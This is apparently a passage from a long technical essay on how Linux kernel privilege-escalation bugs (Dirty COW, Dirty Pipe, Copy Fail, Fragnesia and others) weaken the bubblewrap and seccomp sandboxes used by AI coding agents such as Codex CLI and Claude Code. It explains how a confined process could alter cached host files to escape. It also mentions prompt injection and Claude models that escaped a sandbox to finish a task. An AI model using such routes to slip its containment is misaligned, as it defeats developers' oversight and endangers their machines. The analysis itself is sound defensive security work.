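# Linux kernel root exploits as evidence on the strength of sandboxes that share the kernel

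## What is a shared-kernel sandbox, and why does a kernel bug matter to it?

A sandbox is a set of restrictions that keeps a running program, called a process, away from most of the computer. On Linux, the kernel usually enforces these restrictions. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls memory, files, devices and the permissions of every process. In a shared-kernel sandbox, the confined process makes its requests to the same kernel that serves the rest of the machine. Docker containers normally work this way, and so do the sandboxes inside web browsers. The main alternative is a virtual machine, which gives the confined process its own kernel.

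Coding agents now depend on such sandboxes too. A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read and edit a project's files and run commands. OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code do this on the developer's machine, under the developer's account. A command can do harm because the model made a mistake, or because text in a file or web page steered the model, an attack known as prompt injection. Asking the developer to approve each command is a weak safeguard. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved roughly 93% of prompts and became less attentive as the prompts accumulated. A sandbox for Claude Code cut the number of prompts by 84%. Its strength matters more because it now does part of the checking that a person used to do. The same article mentions Claude models that escaped a sandbox to finish a task.

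### The checks between a process and the machine

The processor runs ordinary programs in a restricted mode, where they can compute with their own memory and do little else. To open a file, start another program or reach the network, a program has to make a system call. It puts the call's number and arguments where the kernel expects them, then executes an instruction that switches the processor into privileged mode at a fixed entry point in the kernel. Kernel code examines the request, carries it out or refuses it, and returns control to the program. Linux has more than three hundred system calls. Every restriction described below is a check that kernel code makes after a call enters the kernel and before it does the requested work.

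The oldest check is on which user a process runs as. Each process has a user number, and each file lists what its owner and everyone else may do with it. User 0 is root, the administrator. Linux splits root's authority into separate powers called capabilities. One lets a process configure the network, and another lets it mount file systems and do much else. The kernel refuses an operation if the process lacks the required capability, which is why part of the Linux sandbox in Chromium, the open-source browser project, drops all inherited capabilities.

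A setuid program is a file marked to run with its owner's authority, usually root's, no matter who starts it. Each one, such as `sudo`, gives an ordinary user a legitimate way to run some code as root. A process can give up this route by setting a flag called no_new_privs. It can still start setuid programs, but they gain no extra authority. Every child process inherits the flag, which cannot be unset. In the Linux kernel documentation's *Landlock*, a process sets this flag before restricting itself further.

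Namespaces change what a process can see. A process in its own mount namespace has its own arrangement of the file system, in which a folder can be missing or read-only. In its own process namespace, it cannot refer to programs outside, so it cannot signal them. In its own network namespace, it has only the network interfaces that somebody puts there. Inside a user namespace, an ordinary user can hold user number 0 and a full set of capabilities, but those powers apply only to things that belong to the namespace. This lets an ordinary user create the other kinds of namespace, which otherwise requires administrator powers.

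A seccomp filter acts earliest, at the entry point. It is a small program attached to a process, and the kernel runs it each time the process makes a system call. The filter can check the call's number and the raw values of its arguments, but it cannot read memory that an argument points to. It can therefore distinguish an internet socket (a connection endpoint) from a local one, but not one file name from another.

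Landlock lets any process, without special rights, limit what it and its future children may do. According to Arch Linux's *Landlock(7)*, a process uses three system calls to set up a policy, which is a set of access rights tied to a file hierarchy (a folder and everything under it). Later versions also cover some network operations.

### One test run

Suppose an agent in Codex CLI has edited some code and is about to run the project's tests. According to OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox* (2026), a helper program first starts bubblewrap, a small Linux tool that builds sandboxes out of namespaces. Bubblewrap creates new user and process namespaces, and a new network namespace when the network is off. It makes the whole file system visible but read-only, then makes the project folder writable, except for a few sensitive folders inside it, such as `.git`. The helper then sets no_new_privs and installs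 a seccomp filter before the test runner starts.

The test runner opens a source file. The filter has no rule against opening files, the path exists in the mount namespace, and the user ID has permission, so the kernel returns the contents. The test runner can also write a results file into the project. Then a badly written test tries to append a line to the developer's `.bashrc`, a file of commands that runs whenever a shell starts. The identity check would allow this, because the process runs as the developer, who owns the file, but the write fails because the file is on a read-only mount.

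Another test tries to download something by opening an internet socket, and the filter blocks the call based on one of its arguments. Even without the filter, the download would fail because the network namespace has no route out. A test that calls `sudo` gains no extra privileges, and one that tries to kill the developer's editor fails because it cannot see that process.

The kernel normally allows a sandboxed test to read the developer's private keys. Read access covers the whole file system unless the user has denied particular paths, so the keys stay on the machine because the test has no network access. A bug that removed only the network restriction would therefore be serious.

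### What Codex CLI and Claude Code use

Codex and Claude Code both use bubblewrap on Linux, but their defaults differ a good deal. The table draws on OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, OpenAI's description of its Codex helper, and Anthropic's sandboxing guide for Claude Code.

| | Codex CLI | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| On by default | Yes | No; the user turns it on |
| Writable folders | The workspace, including temporary directories | The working directory, any added directories and a per-user temporary directory |
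| Network | Off | Only through a proxy that admits approved hosts |
| Seccomp filter | Part of the default design | Optional extra |
| If bubblewrap is missing | Uses a bundled copy and warns the user | Runs commands without a sandbox, unless the user has told it to exit |

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. Its built-in file tools work outside the sandbox and follow Claude Code's permission rules. Its hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments) and local tool servers also run outside, with the developer's full access. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may ask to rerun it outside, unless a setting disables this. Anthropic therefore says the sandbox is not enough on its own for fully unattended runs and recommends running the whole program inside a container, a virtual machine or its separate sandbox runtime.

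The two filters do nearly opposite things. In a copy of the Codex source from early 2026, OpenAI's filter blocks every type of socket except Unix sockets, which connect programs on the same machine. It also blocks seventeen system calls outright. Most of them concern network connections, such as `connect`, `bind` and `listen`. The others are `ptrace`, which lets one process inspect and control another, and the three calls of io_uring, an interface that lets a process queue operations for the kernel without making a separate system call for each. The filter allows all other calls, and if the user turns on full network access, this version of Codex installs no filter. OpenAI added the io_uring rules in February 2026, and in April it also blocked two calls that read and write another process's memory.

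Claude Code's optional filter blocks Unix sockets but no other type. Anthropic relies on the network namespace to stop outside traffic, and it is enough for that, but it protects the kernel less than Codex's filter does. A process in an empty network namespace can still create an internet socket, or one of several obscure kinds, and the kernel code behind that socket still runs. Codex's filter rejects the request before that code starts.

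In March 2026, OpenAI's *Codex* documentation still listed Landlock plus seccomp as the Linux default. Version 0.115 switched the default to bubblewrap, and Landlock is now a fallback that the user must request by name. The fallback lets the process read everything but write only to listed folders, and it cannot express some of the finer file rules. An engineer at OpenAI wrote that switching to it "weakens the default Linux sandbox". Its one advantage is that it needs no user namespace.

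### Can a confined command create another user namespace?

A process that enters a new user namespace gains capabilities there, which give it access to parts of the kernel that normally only an administrator can use. Judging by its code and documentation, Codex lets a sandboxed process do this if the machine's own settings permit it, though a test on a particular machine could come out differently. Codex's filter has no rule against `unshare` or `clone`, the system calls that create namespaces. Bubblewrap has an option that forbids further user namespaces, but OpenAI's description of the flags its helper passes does not include it. Anthropic describes its optional filter as a block on Unix sockets, which would not stop a process from creating a namespace either.

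Whether a confined program can get a usable user namespace then depends on the Linux distribution. Since version 24.04, Ubuntu has used AppArmor, a kernel feature that attaches rules to particular programs, to keep most programs run by ordinary users from using user namespaces. Bubblewrap needs an exception. Anthropic gives instructions for granting one to the `bwrap` program alone, and states that it does not extend to the commands bubblewrap runs. Ubuntu has its own AppArmor profile, which grants the exception specifically to `/usr/bin/bwrap`, as OpenAI noted when a bundled copy of bubblewrap failed to start. With either setup, a confined test run should not get a usable user namespace of its own.

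OpenAI's *Sandbox* guide also gives a command that turns off Ubuntu's restriction entirely, for machines where the helper cannot start. The command gets Codex's sandbox working, but it also lets every program on the machine, including whatever runs inside the sandbox, use user namespaces again. I expect many developers to use this one-line fix, although no figures exist on how many have.

Other distributions leave the choice to the administrator. Debian recommends setting the limit on user namespaces to zero where security requires it, but bubblewrap in its ordinary form then cannot build its sandbox. Landlock may eventually offer a way around this trade-off. Newer Linux kernel documentation includes Landlock rules that let a process restrict its own use of namespaces and capabilities, but the corresponding example for kernel 7.2 does not include them.

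### Why control of the kernel undoes every check

A kernel bug can let an attacker bypass the checks behind the five layers in the test run (user number, capabilities, namespaces, no_new_privs and filter). It is roughly true that an attacker must break all five, but only if the attacker goes through those checks.

The processor separates restricted mode from privileged mode and enforces limits on memory, but namespaces, seccomp filters and the other sandbox layers are implemented in kernel software. The kernel keeps a record for each process, with its user number, capabilities and no_new_privs flag, and references to its namespaces, its seccomp filter and any Landlock rules. Kernel code checks this record when the process makes a request. Somebody who can write to kernel memory at will can change the record, or change how the code reads it, so that the next check passes. One flaw that allows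 such writes is enough to defeat all five layers, because the data for all five are in the same memory.

A common kind of exploitable kernel bug is the use-after-free. The kernel allocates memory for an object, such as an open connection, and frees it when the object is gone. Because of a mistake, another part of the kernel keeps the old address and goes on using it. By then the memory may hold something else, possibly something the attacker chose, and the kernel treats it as the original object. The result can be a harmless crash, but a skilled attacker can also use the bug to read and write kernel memory.

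The layers can still protect against a kernel bug, but only by keeping the process from triggering it. The process can't reach the faulty code if doing so requires a system call that the filter refuses, or a capability that the process lacks and cannot obtain. How well a sandbox enforces its policy is therefore separate from how much kernel code it leaves within reach. Codex's filter was written to enforce a network block, and any reduction it makes in reachable kernel code is largely a side effect.

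Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* notes that sandboxed processes share the host kernel and that a "kernel vulnerability could theoretically enable escape." The guide accepts this risk for some uses. For kernel-level isolation, it recommends a virtual machine or gVisor, which handles most system calls itself instead of passing them to the host. It rates Anthropic's own sandbox runtime "Good" and the two alternatives "Excellent (with correct setup)". The Claude Code guide says the sandbox is "not a complete isolation boundary". OpenAI's guides instead warn about network access, prompt injection and the settings that remove the sandbox.

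In April 2026 the security company Theori published a short script that gave root on nearly every Linux system shipped since 2017. Anthropic, however, reports that in its own experience the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), seccomp and gVisor "have been dependable", and that the part that failed was a proxy it had written itself. This is useful evidence about what tends to break first, but it covers one company's products over about two years, and its list of dependable parts leaves out bubblewrap and the kernel beneath it.

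### Root inside, a write outside, and root on the host

Reports of kernel bugs often say that an attacker "gets root" or "escapes", and the two phrases can cover quite different events.

Root inside a sandbox may give a process no extra power outside it. Any user who can create a user namespace can be user number 0 in it without exploiting a bug, but the kernel still treats that process as the ordinary user when it accesses a file outside. Root in a Docker container is more powerful because, unless the administrator has set up a user namespace, it has the same user number as root on the host. Only the missing capabilities, the namespaces and the filter restrict it. In a virtual machine, the outer boundary remains in place even if an attacker fully controls the inner kernel. Anthropic counts six isolation mechanisms around the virtual machine in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, and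 expects two of them to keep working against an agent with root inside.

A kernel bug can also let a sandboxed process change something outside the sandbox without gaining root. The clearest example involves the page cache. Reading from a disk is slow, so the kernel keeps copies of file contents in memory and gives every process that reads a file the same copy. Bubblewrap's read-only view of the system shows the host's real files, so a confined test run shares those copies with the developer's other programs. The read-only rule makes the kernel refuse requests to write, but it doesn't stop a bug that alters the copy without such a request. Theori's bug, known as Copy Fail, was of this kind. Srnka (2026), in *E2B Sandboxes Aren't Affected by Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431). Here's why*, describes it as a reliable four-byte write into cached pages. The harm depends on the file, ranging from a nuisance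 if it is a manual page to possible control of the machine if it is a program that root runs.

A sandboxed command can also do damage without a kernel bug, by writing to a file that a program outside the sandbox may load later. For this reason, Claude Code blocks sandboxed commands from writing to shell startup files, git hooks and its own settings, even inside the project folder. An attacker who managed to write to one of these files would have the developer's full access, without root.

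Root on the host gives an attacker the most control of the three outcomes. The attacker runs as user 0 with every capability, outside all the namespaces, and can access every file and device. Most published root exploits aim for this, but they usually start from an ordinary, unconfined login. Inside a sandbox, the same exploit may fail because it needs a socket type that the filter blocks or a user namespace that the distribution doesn't allow. If its last step is to run an altered setuid program, no_new_privs stops that program from gaining root, even though the exploit has successfully triggered the bug and a differently written one might succeed. A public root exploit is therefore good evidence that the kernel had a serious vulnerability, but weaker evidence that a confined agent could have used it.

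For a developer working alone on a laptop, root access may not be the greatest danger, because the source code, browser sessions and keys to other systems all belong to the developer's ordinary account. A process that escapes the sandbox can take all of them without gaining root.

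## How did Dirty COW, Dirty Pipe and Copy Fail get past read-only protection?

Each of these bugs let an ordinary process change the kernel's cached copy of a file it was only allowed to read. The sandbox in the test run gives a confined command this same read-only access to most of the machine's files.

In an ordinary write, the kernel checks permissions when a program asks to open the file for writing. It compares the request with the file's permissions, the mount's read-only flag and any Landlock rules. If none of these forbids it, the program gets a handle, and whatever it writes through the handle goes into the page cache. The kernel then marks the changed pages as dirty, meaning it still has to copy them to disk.

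Cached pages have no read-only protection of their own. Kellermann points out in *The Dirty Pipe Vulnerability* that the kernel can always write to the page cache, whatever kind of file or mount the data came from. Read-only protection therefore holds only while every part of the kernel that handles a file's cached pages leaves them unchanged. Quite a few parts handle them, mostly for speed. When a program passes a file's contents to a pipe or a network connection, the `splice` system call lets the kernel hand over references to the cached pages instead of copying them. In Dirty Pipe and the 2026 bugs, such a reference reaches code that writes to the page.

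### Dirty COW

COW stands for copy-on-write. When a program maps a file privately into its memory, it reads the file's cached pages directly. When it first writes to a page, the kernel makes a private copy and applies the write to that copy, so the file doesn't change.

The faulty code looked up the page twice. The first time, it found that the page needed copying and made a private copy. Since the copying was done, it then dropped the "write" mark from the request and looked the page up again. If the private copy had disappeared in the meantime, the second lookup found the file's original cached page. The request no longer counted as a write, so the kernel made no new copy, and the program's data went into the file. A bug that depends on timing like this is called a race condition.

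Wilson and Jayawardena, in *Dirty COW*, date the flaw to 2007 and note that the 2016 fix was partial and had to be completed in 2017. The underlying mistake was older, since Torvalds, in *mm*, the message attached to the 2016 fix, called it an "ancient bug" that he had tried to fix eleven years earlier. That first fix was removed after it caused problems for other developers' work on IBM's s390 mainframes. He wrote that the race was "purely theoretical" then but became easier to trigger as the memory code became more scalable. Kernel developers had therefore known of the mistake, and it became dangerous because the code around it changed. The 2016 fix added a separate flag to record that the copy exists and a check that it still does.

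Dirty COW was in almost every Linux system. According to *Dirty COW and clean commit messages* (Corbet, 2016), the known exploit needed a special file through which a process can access its own memory, but there were other ways to trigger the race on systems without that file. Corbet thought strong sandboxing with seccomp might slow an attacker down but advised against relying on it. One commenter proposed filtering out a memory-management call, but another replied that some versions of the standard C library use that call to give memory back. Attackers were already using the bug when it became public, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Linux kernel memory subsystem copy on write mechanism contains a race condition* (2016).

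### Dirty Pipe

Max Kellermann found Dirty Pipe after customers of a web-hosting company complained about damaged log files. He found 37 damaged files from three months, all ending in the same eight wrong bytes, which were the start of a ZIP archive header. The only program on the server that produced such headers had no permission to write to the logs and never tried to. It read them, sent them through a pipe with `splice`, and then wrote a ZIP header to the pipe.

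A pipe carries data from one process to another. The kernel stores the data as a ring of records, each pointing to a page of memory. If the last page has room, the kernel may add new data to it instead of using a new page. It must not do this when the page belongs to the page cache, so each record has a flag that marks whether the kernel may add to its page.

Two kernel functions written in 2016 created these records without setting their flags, so the flags kept whatever value was already in that memory. This was harmless at first because none of the existing flags mattered much. In 2020, Linux 5.8 moved the "may add data" rule into the flags. From then on, a leftover value could make the kernel add pipe data to a page that belonged to a file. Kellermann's server had been triggering this bug by chance.

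Once Kellermann understood the cause, he could trigger the write on purpose without having to win a race. The process still needed read access to the file, and it could not change the first byte of a page (usually 4,096 bytes) or make the file longer. The bug worked even on read-only mounts, including CD-ROMs, because the kernel does not check file permissions when a process writes to a pipe.

The kernel does not mark a page dirty when data reaches it this way, so it normally does not write the change to disk. The change is lost at the next reboot or when the kernel reclaims the memory, unless another process legitimately modifies the same page first, which causes the kernel to save both changes.

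### Copy Fail

Copy Fail came from three changes to the kernel's encryption code, according to Im's *Copy Fail* (2026). In 2011, developers added an algorithm called authencesn for encrypted network traffic. While decrypting, it used the caller's output memory as scratch space. In 2015, the kernel let ordinary programs use this kind of algorithm through a special type of socket, AF_ALG, and supply input by `splice`. After a rewrite the same year, authencesn wrote four bytes past the end of its proper output. Input and output were still separate, so the stray bytes landed in the calling program's own memory.

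After the third change, an optimisation made in 2017, the kernel linked part of the input onto the end of the output instead of copying it. If the input came from a file, the linked part was the file's cached pages, and authencesn now wrote its four stray bytes into them. The decryption then failed and returned an error, but the kernel never restored the original bytes.

With Copy Fail, a process could choose the file, the position and the four bytes to write, and could repeat the write without limit. It needed read access to the file and an AF_ALG socket, which any program can create by default. It needed no capability or user namespace, and the exploit did not depend on timing. Im reports that one unmodified script gave root on Ubuntu 24.04, Amazon Linux 2023, Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10.1 and SUSE 16. The fix removed the 2017 optimisation. According to the accompanying message, which Schaumann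 (2026) reproduces in *CVE-2026-31431*, "there is no benefit in operating in-place" in that code.

Taeyang Lee, a researcher at Theori, noticed that `splice` could carry cached file pages into the encryption code. He gave that observation to the company's AI scanning tool, which found Copy Fail in about an hour, along with at least one other bug that could give an attacker root access.

The table combines version details from the CERT Coordination Center, Kellermann and Schaumann with the limits described above.

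| | Dirty COW | Dirty Pipe | Copy Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE number | CVE-2016-5195 | CVE-2022-0847 | CVE-2026-31431 |
| First vulnerable kernel | 2.6.22 (2007) | 5.8 (2020) | 4.14 (2017) |
| First fixed releases | 4.8.3, 4.7.9, 4.4.26 | 5.16.11, 5.15.25, 5.10.102 | 7.0, 6.19.12, 6.18.22 |
| What a process could change | Contents of a file it could read | The same, except the first byte of each page | The same, four bytes at a time |
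| Main condition | Winning a race | Use of pipes and `splice` | Use of an AF_ALG socket |

The first vulnerable kernel version only roughly indicates which machines had a bug, because distributions maintain old kernels for years. *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (Stanescu, 2026) lists every Ubuntu release before 26.04 as affected by Copy Fail, though the two oldest were affected only if they ran a newer kernel than the one they first shipped with.

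### Dirty Frag and Fragnesia

Two more bugs of the same kind followed within weeks, in code that handles encrypted network packets. ESP, part of the IPsec standard, encrypts packets one by one. When a packet arrives, the kernel can save time by decrypting it in place, writing the result over the encrypted data. It should do this only if nothing else shares the packet's memory. A marker on the packet indicates that some of its memory is shared, for example with a cached file, and that the kernel must make a copy first.

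Dirty Frag is a pair of flaws. In the first, the kernel set the marker on packets sent over TCP but not on those sent over UDP, so ESP decrypted straight over the shared pages, as Debian's *CVE-2026-43284* explains. The second flaw is in RxRPC, a protocol that supports the AFS distributed file system, according to Ubuntu's *Dirty Frag Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability mitigations*. This flaw allows a similar write without the attacker having to create namespaces. The University of Cologne's *Vulnerabilities CVE-2026-43284 ("Dirty Frag"), and CVE-2026-43500 ("Copy Fail 2"), and CVE-2026-46300* warns that disabling the module behind Copy Fail does not stop Dirty Frag.

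In Fragnesia, the kernel set the marker but then lost it. To save space, the kernel sometimes merges the data of two packets, and according to Debian's *CVE-2026-46300*, the merged packet could contain shared pages but no marker. The discoverers, as reported in James (2026), *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)*, say the bug lets a process set any byte in the cached copy of a read-only file without winning a race. Fragnesia is separate from Dirty Frag and has its own patch, but Ubuntu's *Fragnesia Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability mitigations* notes that it affects the same ESP modules, so disabling them stops it too. Intruder's *CVE-2026-46300* (2026) shows that the US cybersecurity agency CISA added Fragnesia to its list of exploited bugs in October. By then researchers had described another bug in these components, DirtyClone (Stanescu, 2026, *DirtyClone Linux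 kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability fixes available*).

Copy Fail, the ESP half of Dirty Frag, and Fragnesia all come from code that decrypts data in place to avoid copying it. More bugs of this kind probably remain, since any kernel code that accepts pages by reference and later writes to them could have the same flaw. The people who found these bugs in 2026 have also shown others where to look.

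### Why read-only mounts, namespaces and Landlock do not stop the write

A mount namespace gives a process its own view of the file system, but not its own cached copies of the files. Im (2026) explains in *Copy Fail: From Pod to Host* that when two processes open the same underlying file, the kernel directs both to the same cached pages, whatever namespaces they are in.

A read-only mount does not stop Dirty Pipe or Copy Fail, because the process never requests write access to the file. It opens the file for reading, which the sandbox allows, and then operates on a pipe or a socket, where the kernel does not check the file's mount. The same reasoning applies to Landlock, although this is inferred from how Landlock works, not from a test. Its file rules cover actions such as opening a file for writing, and it has no rule for kernel code that alters a page while decrypting something.

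Container images have a further safeguard that fails for the same reason. Containers on one machine often share the lower layers of their file systems to save space. If a container tries to change a shared file, the kernel first makes a private copy. Copy Fail skips this step, so the change appears in every container that uses the layer. Tools that compare files on disk with known checksums miss the change, because the disk still holds the original.

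A sandbox can still protect a file by keeping the process from reading it. All of these bugs require the attacker to open the target or otherwise get hold of its cached pages. If the file is missing from the mount namespace, or a Landlock rule denies read access, the process has nothing to pass to the faulty code. Giving the sandbox its own copy of a file should also work, since a separate file has separate cached pages. But a build needs to read a compiler, libraries and a shell, so the sandbox can't hide them, and copying them all takes disk space and time. Tools such as bubblewrap make the host's files visible because this is quick and lets the project build as it does outside the sandbox.

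### What no_new_privs does and does not block

After changing four bytes in a cached file, an attacker still needs a more privileged process to use that file before they can become root. The public exploits for Copy Fail and Fragnesia both alter the cached copy of `su`, a setuid program, and then start it, so the kernel runs the altered code as root.

The no_new_privs flag blocks only this last step. It has no effect on the write, because the write does not start a program or require any privilege. The cached copy of `su` stays altered for everyone on the machine, and anyone outside the sandbox who runs it before the kernel drops the page will run the attacker's code.

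*CVE-2026-31431: Copy Fail vs. rootless containers* (2026) describes a run of the exploit under conditions similar to no_new_privs. The experimenter ran it under a tracing tool to record its system calls. Linux withholds setuid rights from a traced program so that an ordinary user cannot take control of a privileged process. The exploit still replaced the cached contents of `su`, but the kernel refused when the altered program asked to become user 0. The same request succeeded without the tracing tool. The kernel withheld the rights for a different reason than it would under no_new_privs, so the run did not test that flag directly. It does show that the exploit can still alter the cached file when the kernel blocks the gain in privilege.

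Besides setuid programs, an attacker can target any file that a more privileged process runs or loads, such as a program that a system service starts on a schedule or a library that many programs share.

### Tests in Kubernetes and rootless Podman

The clearest test was on Kubernetes, the most widely used system for running containers across many machines. Im went from a container with no special privileges on Amazon's managed Kubernetes service to a shell on the host machine. The shell's working directory exists only on the host, which is good evidence that the shell was running outside the container.

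The file that Copy Fail altered in this test was `runc`, the program that the host runs as root to start containers. In 2019 its developers had fixed an earlier escape by giving each container a temporary copy of `runc`, so that a container could not overwrite the original. They later replaced the copy with a read-only view of the host's own file, which saved memory by letting all containers share the same cached pages. This was reasonable as long as read-only views worked, but it put the host's cached `runc` within reach of a container. The host ran the altered program the next time it used `runc`. The attack did not depend on a setuid program.

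Im also shows that one container can affect another without reaching the host. In the demonstration, two unrelated containers shared a Python layer. Code in the first changed a cached Python file, and the second loaded the changed version. A separate article, *copy.fail*, describes a similar route on Talos Linux, a minimal operating system for Kubernetes. There, a privileged container runs a network tool every few seconds and may share the tool's file with an attacker's container. The article includes no output from a run, and the route works only if the two containers share the layer containing that file, so it is weaker evidence than Im's result. The Talos developers treated the threat as real and published an advisory.

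The rootless Podman test seemed to give the opposite result. Podman runs containers much as Docker does, and in rootless mode it puts them in a user namespace. The experimenter, who helps run the GNOME desktop project's build machines, tried the public exploit on Fedora 43 with a vulnerable kernel. The write succeeded, and the exploit produced a root prompt inside the container. On the host, that "root" was user 1000, the unprivileged account that had started Podman. It could not read the host's password file or change system files.

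The experimenter concluded that rootless containers had handled the attack as expected. That is true of this exploit, whose last step is to run `su` inside the container. A day later the experimenter added that the page cache was still shared, and that other containers built from the same image could run an altered program. Two features of the set-up limit how far the result applies to other sandboxes. The experimenter had to turn off seccomp filtering to allow tracing, so the test does not show whether Podman's usual filter would have blocked the exploit. The container also had its own image with its own `su`, a different file from the host's, so altering it did not alter anything the host would run.

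### How Docker's first fix fell short

People who could not yet update their kernel could block AF_ALG sockets as a stopgap. Few programs need these sockets, and Im lists a seccomp rule against them as an effective control. Docker (2026) found that the rule was harder to write than it looked.

Docker's default filter had allowed AF_ALG sockets. Version 29.4.2 changed it to refuse them by checking the first argument of the `socket` system call, which gives the socket's address family. But Linux on ordinary PC processors also keeps `socketcall`, an older system call from 32-bit systems that handles many network operations, including creating sockets. Its caller puts the arguments for the operation in memory and passes the kernel their address. A seccomp filter cannot follow that address, so it cannot tell an AF_ALG socket from a harmless one.

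Docker therefore blocked `socketcall` entirely, wrongly assuming that only very old programs still used it. This cut off networking for many 32-bit programs, including anything written in Go and built for 32-bit PCs, and for software such as the game tool SteamCMD and the Windows compatibility layer Wine. Allowing the call again would have reopened the hole to 64-bit programs as well as 32-bit ones, because a 64-bit process on a PC can switch into 32-bit mode and make the call.

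Docker 29.4.3 allowed `socketcall` again and moved the main check to a new rule in its AppArmor profile and a similar one for SELinux, another kernel feature for access control. The kernel applies these rules when it creates the socket. By then it has read the arguments itself, so the rules work for both `socket` and `socketcall`. Docker kept the seccomp rule as a second layer. On a host with neither AppArmor nor SELinux active, the route through `socketcall` stays open. The SELinux rule also requires Docker to run with SELinux support turned on.

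A filter that inspects arguments is therefore reliable only if it can read the arguments of every system call that leads to the same kernel code. Someone writing a rule against one call may overlook an older one that does the same job. A filter can avoid this problem by refusing all calls made in 32-bit mode, since the kernel passes it the mode of each call. This would have broken 32-bit software for Docker's users, but a sandbox for running a project's tests could often do without 32-bit support.

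### What this means for a bubblewrap sandbox

Bubblewrap shows a confined test run the host's own files on a read-only mount, much as each Kubernetes container had a read-only view of the host's `runc`. If the kernel still has Copy Fail and the test run can create an AF_ALG socket, it should be able to change the cached copy of any program it can read, including the many that a developer's machine runs outside the sandbox all day. The attacker's code then runs with the developer's full access if the developer's own shell or editor uses the changed file, or as root if a system service uses it. This is an inference, but the Kubernetes test covered the main steps, in which a process writes through a read-only mount and another process outside the container later uses the changed file.

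A bubblewrap sandbox is more exposed than the Podman container in that it uses the host's system files, while the container had its own set. The sandbox's user namespace and no_new_privs would make the public exploit fail at the last step, as something similar did under tracing. A developer who saw that failure might wrongly conclude that the sandbox had worked. But the file would already have been altered, and ending the sandboxed process would not restore it. The altered pages would stay in memory until the kernel dropped them or the machine restarted.

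Whether the process can create the socket depends on the agent. Claude Code's optional filter blocks only Unix sockets, so Copy Fail should be reachable with or without it. The network namespace would not block Copy Fail either, because an AF_ALG socket gives access to the kernel's encryption code and needs no network. Codex's default filter blocks every socket type except Unix sockets. This rules out AF_ALG and the network sockets that Dirty Frag and Fragnesia use, provided that the filter also blocks calls made in 32-bit mode. In the version described earlier, turning on full network access removes this protection.

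The same filter would probably have done little to stop the two older bugs. Dirty Pipe needs only pipes, `splice` and a readable file, and Codex's list of blocked calls includes none of the calls it uses. Blocking `splice` would have stopped it, with some loss of speed and compatibility, but someone would have had to foresee the danger, and before 2022 `splice` looked like a harmless way to move data faster. Dirty COW is even harder to filter because the bug was in the code that manages every program's memory.

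## Why do user namespaces expose so many kernel bugs?

Any process could reach the code behind Dirty COW, Dirty Pipe and Copy Fail. Many other kernel bugs are in code that runs only if the calling process holds a capability, which used to keep ordinary users from reaching them. That changed in 2013, when Linux 3.8 let an ordinary user create a user namespace and hold every capability inside it.

The kernel confines those capabilities to the namespace with two kinds of check. To do something that affects the whole machine, such as loading a driver or setting the clock, a process needs the capability on the host. To act on a resource that belongs to a namespace, it needs the capability only in the user namespace that owns the resource. A process that creates a user namespace can also create a network namespace owned by that user namespace, and set up interfaces and firewall rules there. If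 the kernel code is correct, this is harmless because the network is private and empty.

The kernel runs the same firewall code for a namespace's private network as for the machine's real one, and keeps the data for both in the same memory. A bug in that code can therefore corrupt the kernel for the whole machine. Developers wrote much of the code when only root could call it, and a bug that only root can trigger matters little, since root controls the machine anyway. *Three bypasses of Ubuntu's unprivileged user namespace restrictions*, a 2025 advisory from the security company Qualys, quotes a slide's claim that user namespaces "exposed many interfaces that previously saw little security scrutiny".

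| Capability inside the namespace | Kernel code it opens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| CAP_SYS_ADMIN | Mounting and setting up some file systems | CVE-2022-0185 |
| CAP_NET_ADMIN | Packet filtering, traffic scheduling, network interfaces | CVE-2024-1086 |
| CAP_NET_RAW | Raw packet sockets | CVE-2025-38617 |

User namespaces help attackers a great deal. Synacktiv's *Old bug, shallow bug*, which describes an attack on Ubuntu at the 2023 Pwn2Own hacking contest, notes that most of the interesting kernel functions are behind permission checks, and that user namespaces gave access to all of them on Ubuntu at the time.

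### CVE-2022-0185 and the missing filter

Before mounting a file system, a program can set options for it with `fsconfig`, the system call through which, as CrowdStrike's *CVE-2022-0185* (2022) explains, an attacker reaches this bug. For older file systems, the kernel collects the options as text in a buffer of one page, or 4,096 bytes. Each new option needs two further bytes, for a comma and an end marker. The kernel therefore refused an option if

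length > 4096 − 2 − size

where "size" is the number of bytes already in the buffer. Once the buffer held 4,095 bytes, the right-hand side should have come to −1. The kernel did the sum in unsigned arithmetic, which has no negative numbers, so the result wrapped round to an enormous positive one. Any length then passed the check, and the kernel copied the option past the end of the buffer, over whatever came next in memory. The fix changed the test to size + length + 2 > 4096, which involves no subtraction.

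Linux 5.1 introduced the bug in 2019. By the time Will (2022) disclosed it in *Linux kernel*, the finders had one exploit that gave root on Ubuntu 20.04 and another that escaped from a container on Google's hardened Container-Optimized OS.

Setting up a file system this way requires CAP_SYS_ADMIN, which containers do not normally have. But the kernel checks for it only in the process's current namespace. An ordinary process could create a user namespace and a mount namespace together, hold CAP_SYS_ADMIN there, and call the faulty code. Red Hat's *CVE-2022-0185* describes the attacker as unprivileged only where the system lets ordinary users create user namespaces. Elsewhere, the attacker must already have the capability.

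Inside a container, whether the attack worked depended on seccomp. According to the security company Sysdig, an attacker can get the capability through `unshare` unless a seccomp filter blocks that call. Docker's default filter blocks it for containers without CAP_SYS_ADMIN. This protection did not require knowing about the bug or `fsconfig`, because it blocked the way to get the capability. Kubernetes, however, started containers without a filter unless the administrator asked for one, even when it used Docker to run them. The same container on the same kernel could therefore be vulnerable under Kubernetes but not under plain Docker. Binary Defense reports that researchers at Aqua found default set-ups of Docker under Kubernetes vulnerable and got a root shell.

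Fragnesia, the page-cache bug of May 2026, also needs a user namespace. Kubernetes' looser pod security standards do not prevent the `unshare` call, as webhosting.today (2026) warns, but its warning is too broad because it covers all the standards. The strictest one requires a seccomp filter, and the usual default filter blocks the call.

### Packet filtering and packet sockets

Most of the kernel bugs that user namespaces expose are in network code. According to the documentation for Apptainer, a container tool for scientific computing, almost all recent exploits that entered through user namespaces also used network namespaces. Solar Designer (2024), in *Linux*, relayed this shortly after attackers exploited CVE-2024-1086.

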